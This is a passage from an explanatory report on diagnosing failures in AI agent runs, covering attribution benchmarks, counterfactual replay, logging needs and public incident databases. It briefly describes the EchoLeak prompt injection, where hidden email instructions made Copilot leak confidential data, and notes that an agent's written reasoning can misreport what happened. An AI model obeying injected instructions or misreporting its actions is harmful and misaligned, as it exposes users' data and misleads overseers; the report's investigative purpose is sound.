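On the short logs, random guessing found the decisive step more often than any of the three procedures. Providing the correct answer helped somewhat. Across both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer, the highest average accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. In the longest logs, all three procedures almost never found the step.

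On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once procedure came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, which would shorten a person's search through a log of 100 steps. All three procedures also correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across those logs. A provider could therefore combine many unreliable diagnoses to decide which agent to improve first, provided that the mistaken diagnoses do not all tend to blame the same agent.

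### Higher scores in 2026

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, more than tripled the accuracy of failure attribution on long logs. Their method, EMFA, maps which steps used the output of earlier ones and traces the wrong answer back through that map. It also looks for loops where agents repeat themselves without progress. It keeps at most four candidate causes and uses a model to judge which repair would have made the run succeed.

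EMFA and the 2025 experiment both used GPT-4o, so EMFA's gain came from organising the log and not from a better model. EMFA did worse with three newer models, perhaps because its developers had tuned the instructions to GPT-4o. On long logs, it scored highest of the eleven methods compared, but it beat the runner-up by only two of the 58 logs.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Its method finds the decisive step without a language model, by learning from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish that step from the others in the same log.

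| Failures | Method | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, short logs (Who and When) | Binary search, 2025 | 16.6% |
| Natural, short logs (Who and When) | EMFA, 2026 | 50.0% |
| Natural, long logs (Who and When) | Step by step, 2025 | 8.8% |
| Natural, long logs (Who and When) | EMFA, 2026 | 32.8% |
| Natural (TraceElephant) | RecordRoute, 2026 | 27.1% |
| Injected (Who&When Pro) | RecordRoute, 2026 | 90.9% |

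The last two rows differ mainly in where the failures came from. *ReCast* (2026) describes how researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. The resulting labels are more certain than those from expert judgement, because the researchers know which step they changed and that the change caused the failure.

But inserting an error can leave traces that reveal where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that one agent's runs in the collection contain no reasoning after the inserted error, so a program that always chose the final step containing any reasoning would be right in 99.7% of cases, without any understanding of the error. Cues of this kind may account for part of RecordRoute's 90.9%. Its 27.1% on natural failures better indicates what an investigator could expect, though RecordRoute read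 at most 800 characters of each step.

Small collections also make it hard to tell which method is best. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that a leading language model scored highest at locating errors in 126 natural failures, but the sample was too small to show that it was better than seven others. Asking for a single answer may be part of the difficulty. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that some newer tests accept several defensible causes for each failure. That suits the dosing log, where a reasonable investigator could blame step 2 or step 4.

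### Diagnosing ordinary software

In OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark on a related problem, a model receives the records of a large software system during a failure and must work out what went wrong. The records are text logs, traces of which component called which, and measurements such as processor load. The 335 failures come from three datasets called Telecom, Bank and Market.

OpenRCA's own agent writes and runs code to analyse the measurements, then checks its conclusions against the logs and traces. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the benchmark has been consistently low. The agent often left files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it found, much as a five-whys team can stop at the first plausible chain of causes.

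Models from 2026 do far better, especially when they can choose how to investigate. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 90 failures from eight collections, including 14 from OpenRCA. OpenRCA's agent, running on three mid-priced models, named a faulty component as its first answer in 43% of cases. A simple program that let the same models write their own database queries reached 73%. The best run combined a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and reached 88.9%. That run cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes per failure.

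In another case where the failure showed up away from its cause, an online shop's inventory service became unreachable. It stopped receiving requests but produced no errors, while the shopping-cart service that depended on it logged many refused connections. Several older methods wrongly identified the cart service as the cause because they looked for errors or rising measurements. Codex compared every component before and during the failure, traced the refused connections and identified the inventory service.

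These scores probably overstate how well the same models would do on a live system. Bi and colleagues screened 542 failures and excluded 56 because the records showed no evidence of the fault. They also excluded failures with several simultaneous faults, like the three that overlapped at Anthropic.

Records of ordinary software also show the same system working normally just before the failure, whereas a single failed agent run has no such normal period. With the software records, a model can therefore look for what changed, as in change analysis.

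### Replaying a run with one step changed

Counterfactual replay estimates how much a single step in an agent's run affects the chance of failure. The investigator restores a failed run to the point just after that step, changes the step's output, and lets the agent continue from there many times. The investigator also runs a second set from the same point with the original output. The difference between the two failure rates is the estimated effect of the step.

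For the dosing log, the results might be:

| Restart after | What the investigator does | Wrong orders in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Keeps the weight of 154 kg | 80 |
| Step 2 | Changes it to 70 kg | 2 |
| Step 4 | Keeps the missing check result | 90 |
| Step 4 | Inserts a warning that the dose is too high | 3 |

Correcting either step would almost certainly have prevented the wrong order. The 2025 labelling rule would select step 2 because it came earlier. Replay gives no reason to prefer that step. The hospital should choose the fix that would have prevented more of the other wrong doses in its logs.

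Language models choose their words partly at random, so the investigator needs many reruns. Here the agent recovers from the wrong weight in 20 reruns out of 100 without any help. If an investigator edited five irrelevant details and reran the agent once after each, the chance that at least one edit would seem to cure the failure is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

An investigator needs fewer reruns to confirm a large effect. Ten of each kind would be enough to tell a failure rate of 80% from one of 2%, but telling 6% from 3% would take about 750 of each.

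Randomness can also hide the failure. Suppose the agent misreads the unit so rarely that only 4 complete runs in 100 end in a wrong order. An engineer who repeats the whole task ten times then has a 66% chance of never seeing the failure. The results of complete investigations also vary from run to run. When Bi and colleagues ran Codex three times on the same 90 failures with the same cheaper model, it scored 62%, 69% and 76%. The scores varied much less with a stronger model.

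A changed model version is a more serious limit because more reruns cannot overcome it. If the supplier has retired the version that misread the weight, a replay on its successor shows only how the successor behaves. The tools must also respond as they did in the original run. The checking tool that timed out then will probably work now, which would make the failure disappear for the wrong reason. The investigator therefore has to play back the recorded tool responses, and do so in an isolated copy of the system so that the reruns do not file real orders.

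Repeatedly rerunning a long task also uses a lot of resources, as Liao and colleagues point out. EMFA avoids reruns by asking a model whether a repair would have worked, but this prediction can be wrong for the same reasons as the original diagnosis. A sensible compromise is to let a model choose a few likely causes and rerun the task to test only those.

### The records an investigator would need

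Replay is possible only if someone has kept the material it requires. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three classes of cause and lists the records that would help an investigator test each one. The table applies this scheme to the dosing log.

| Class of cause | What it covers | In the dosing log | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, standing instructions, the program around the model | The program allows an order without a check result | System documentation, change logs, a log from each component |
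| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | The record gives the weight in pounds; the checking tool times out | The user's request, the data retrieved, each tool's version, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent treats pounds as kilograms and continues without a result | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

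"Cognitive" here refers to a flaw in the agent's visible behaviour, whether or not the agent thinks as a person does. The three classes overlap in places, and one failure usually involves all of them. Identifying each cause helps when choosing a repair, because different people control different causes. For example, the provider can change the program, and the hospital can record weights in kilograms.

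The model's written reasoning is often the most revealing record, but investigators should treat it only as a lead. Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match how the model chose its action. In the dosing log, for example, the model might write that the tool approved the order when the tool's own log shows a timeout.

To reconstruct a run, an investigator also needs the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, and the same software environment. Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include the version, other harmless details, and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs, which may contain private data, and show them to investigators on request.

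How long companies keep logs matters as much as what they record. In 2025 Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have the companies store nothing. Anthropic told customers about its routing fault 35 days after it began, so under a 30-day limit the earliest affected requests would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as financial decisions, even before anyone reports an incident.

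Their main case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. The public account shows that Copilot's filters missed both the instructions and the leak. It does not show whether the model failed to distinguish the instructions from the user's own, or classified them as hostile and followed them anyway. These two faults would need different fixes, so outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft's was adequate.

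The scheme is still a proposal. EchoLeak shows which questions the scheme raises, but nobody has shown that investigators find causes more often when they use it.

### What public reports can and cannot show

Most people outside the companies involved never see the logs and rely on public databases of AI incidents, which draw largely on news stories. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that in 2024 Simon Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from such reports and arrange them in fault trees.

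A model can quickly draft a tree of possible causes from a written account of an incident, and it may list causes that a tired analyst would miss. From an account of a double dose, it could suggest a misread weight, a wrong formula, a failed check or a hurried pharmacist. But if the account doesn't mention a timeout, the model can only guess that one occurred. Someone with access to the logs still has to check each branch, and the tree itself provides no evidence for estimating how likely any branch is.

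News reports are better evidence of what organisations say they did after an incident. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one article per entry. A language model extracted the responses reported in each article. It found none in 2,803 entries, and the researchers classified 6,893 of the rest into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry.

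The most common response was an investigation, which appeared in 33% of the classified entries. Reporting or disclosure appeared in 31%, and action by courts or the police in 24%. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in 3% to 4%, depending on the database.

The high figure for investigations may include police inquiries as well as engineers' searches for the cause, because the model received the names of the types without their definitions. The count also includes announced actions, whether or not anyone carried them out. For example, the technology news site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after finding errors in many of them. In February it was reportedly preparing to start again, so a database that recorded only the January announcement would count a correction that did not last.

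The choice of article probably adds to the problem, because for one of the databases Popchanovska and colleagues used the first report linked to each incident. On the first day, a company can promise an investigation, but it rarely knows the cause and cannot yet have checked whether a repair worked. Later articles might show more investigations that ended in a finding and more repairs that failed.

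The classification was fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's matched each other. In a separate check, another model rated 87% of the extracted statements as faithful to the article. Most of the unfaithful statements left out a qualification, such as that a company was only alleged to have done something.

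The bias of news coverage is harder to correct. Lawsuits and fines appear often because they are public, but companies usually don't disclose that they have retrained a model or added a test. News outlets report open denials but seldom report silence, so the 3% to 4% figure is probably too low. The earlier study that compared 480 incidents with the duties in the AI Act had the same weakness.

Companies' internal records give some idea of how much public databases leave out. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI. People reported 38.3% of those incidents, and automated monitors presumably caught the rest. Among the 480 public incidents, the companies themselves caught 5%. The two samples contain different kinds of failure, but a gap that wide fits the bias in public databases towards failures that monitoring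 missed.

Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and attribute much of the difficulty to inconsistent records. On the European Commission's reporting form, reporters first answer open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, whereas on the OECD's they choose among detailed categories. Some databases include near misses and others do not. There is also no agreed way to count recurring failures. Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin 24 times, which could count as one incident or 24, and an analyst who combines two databases may be mixing both ways of counting.
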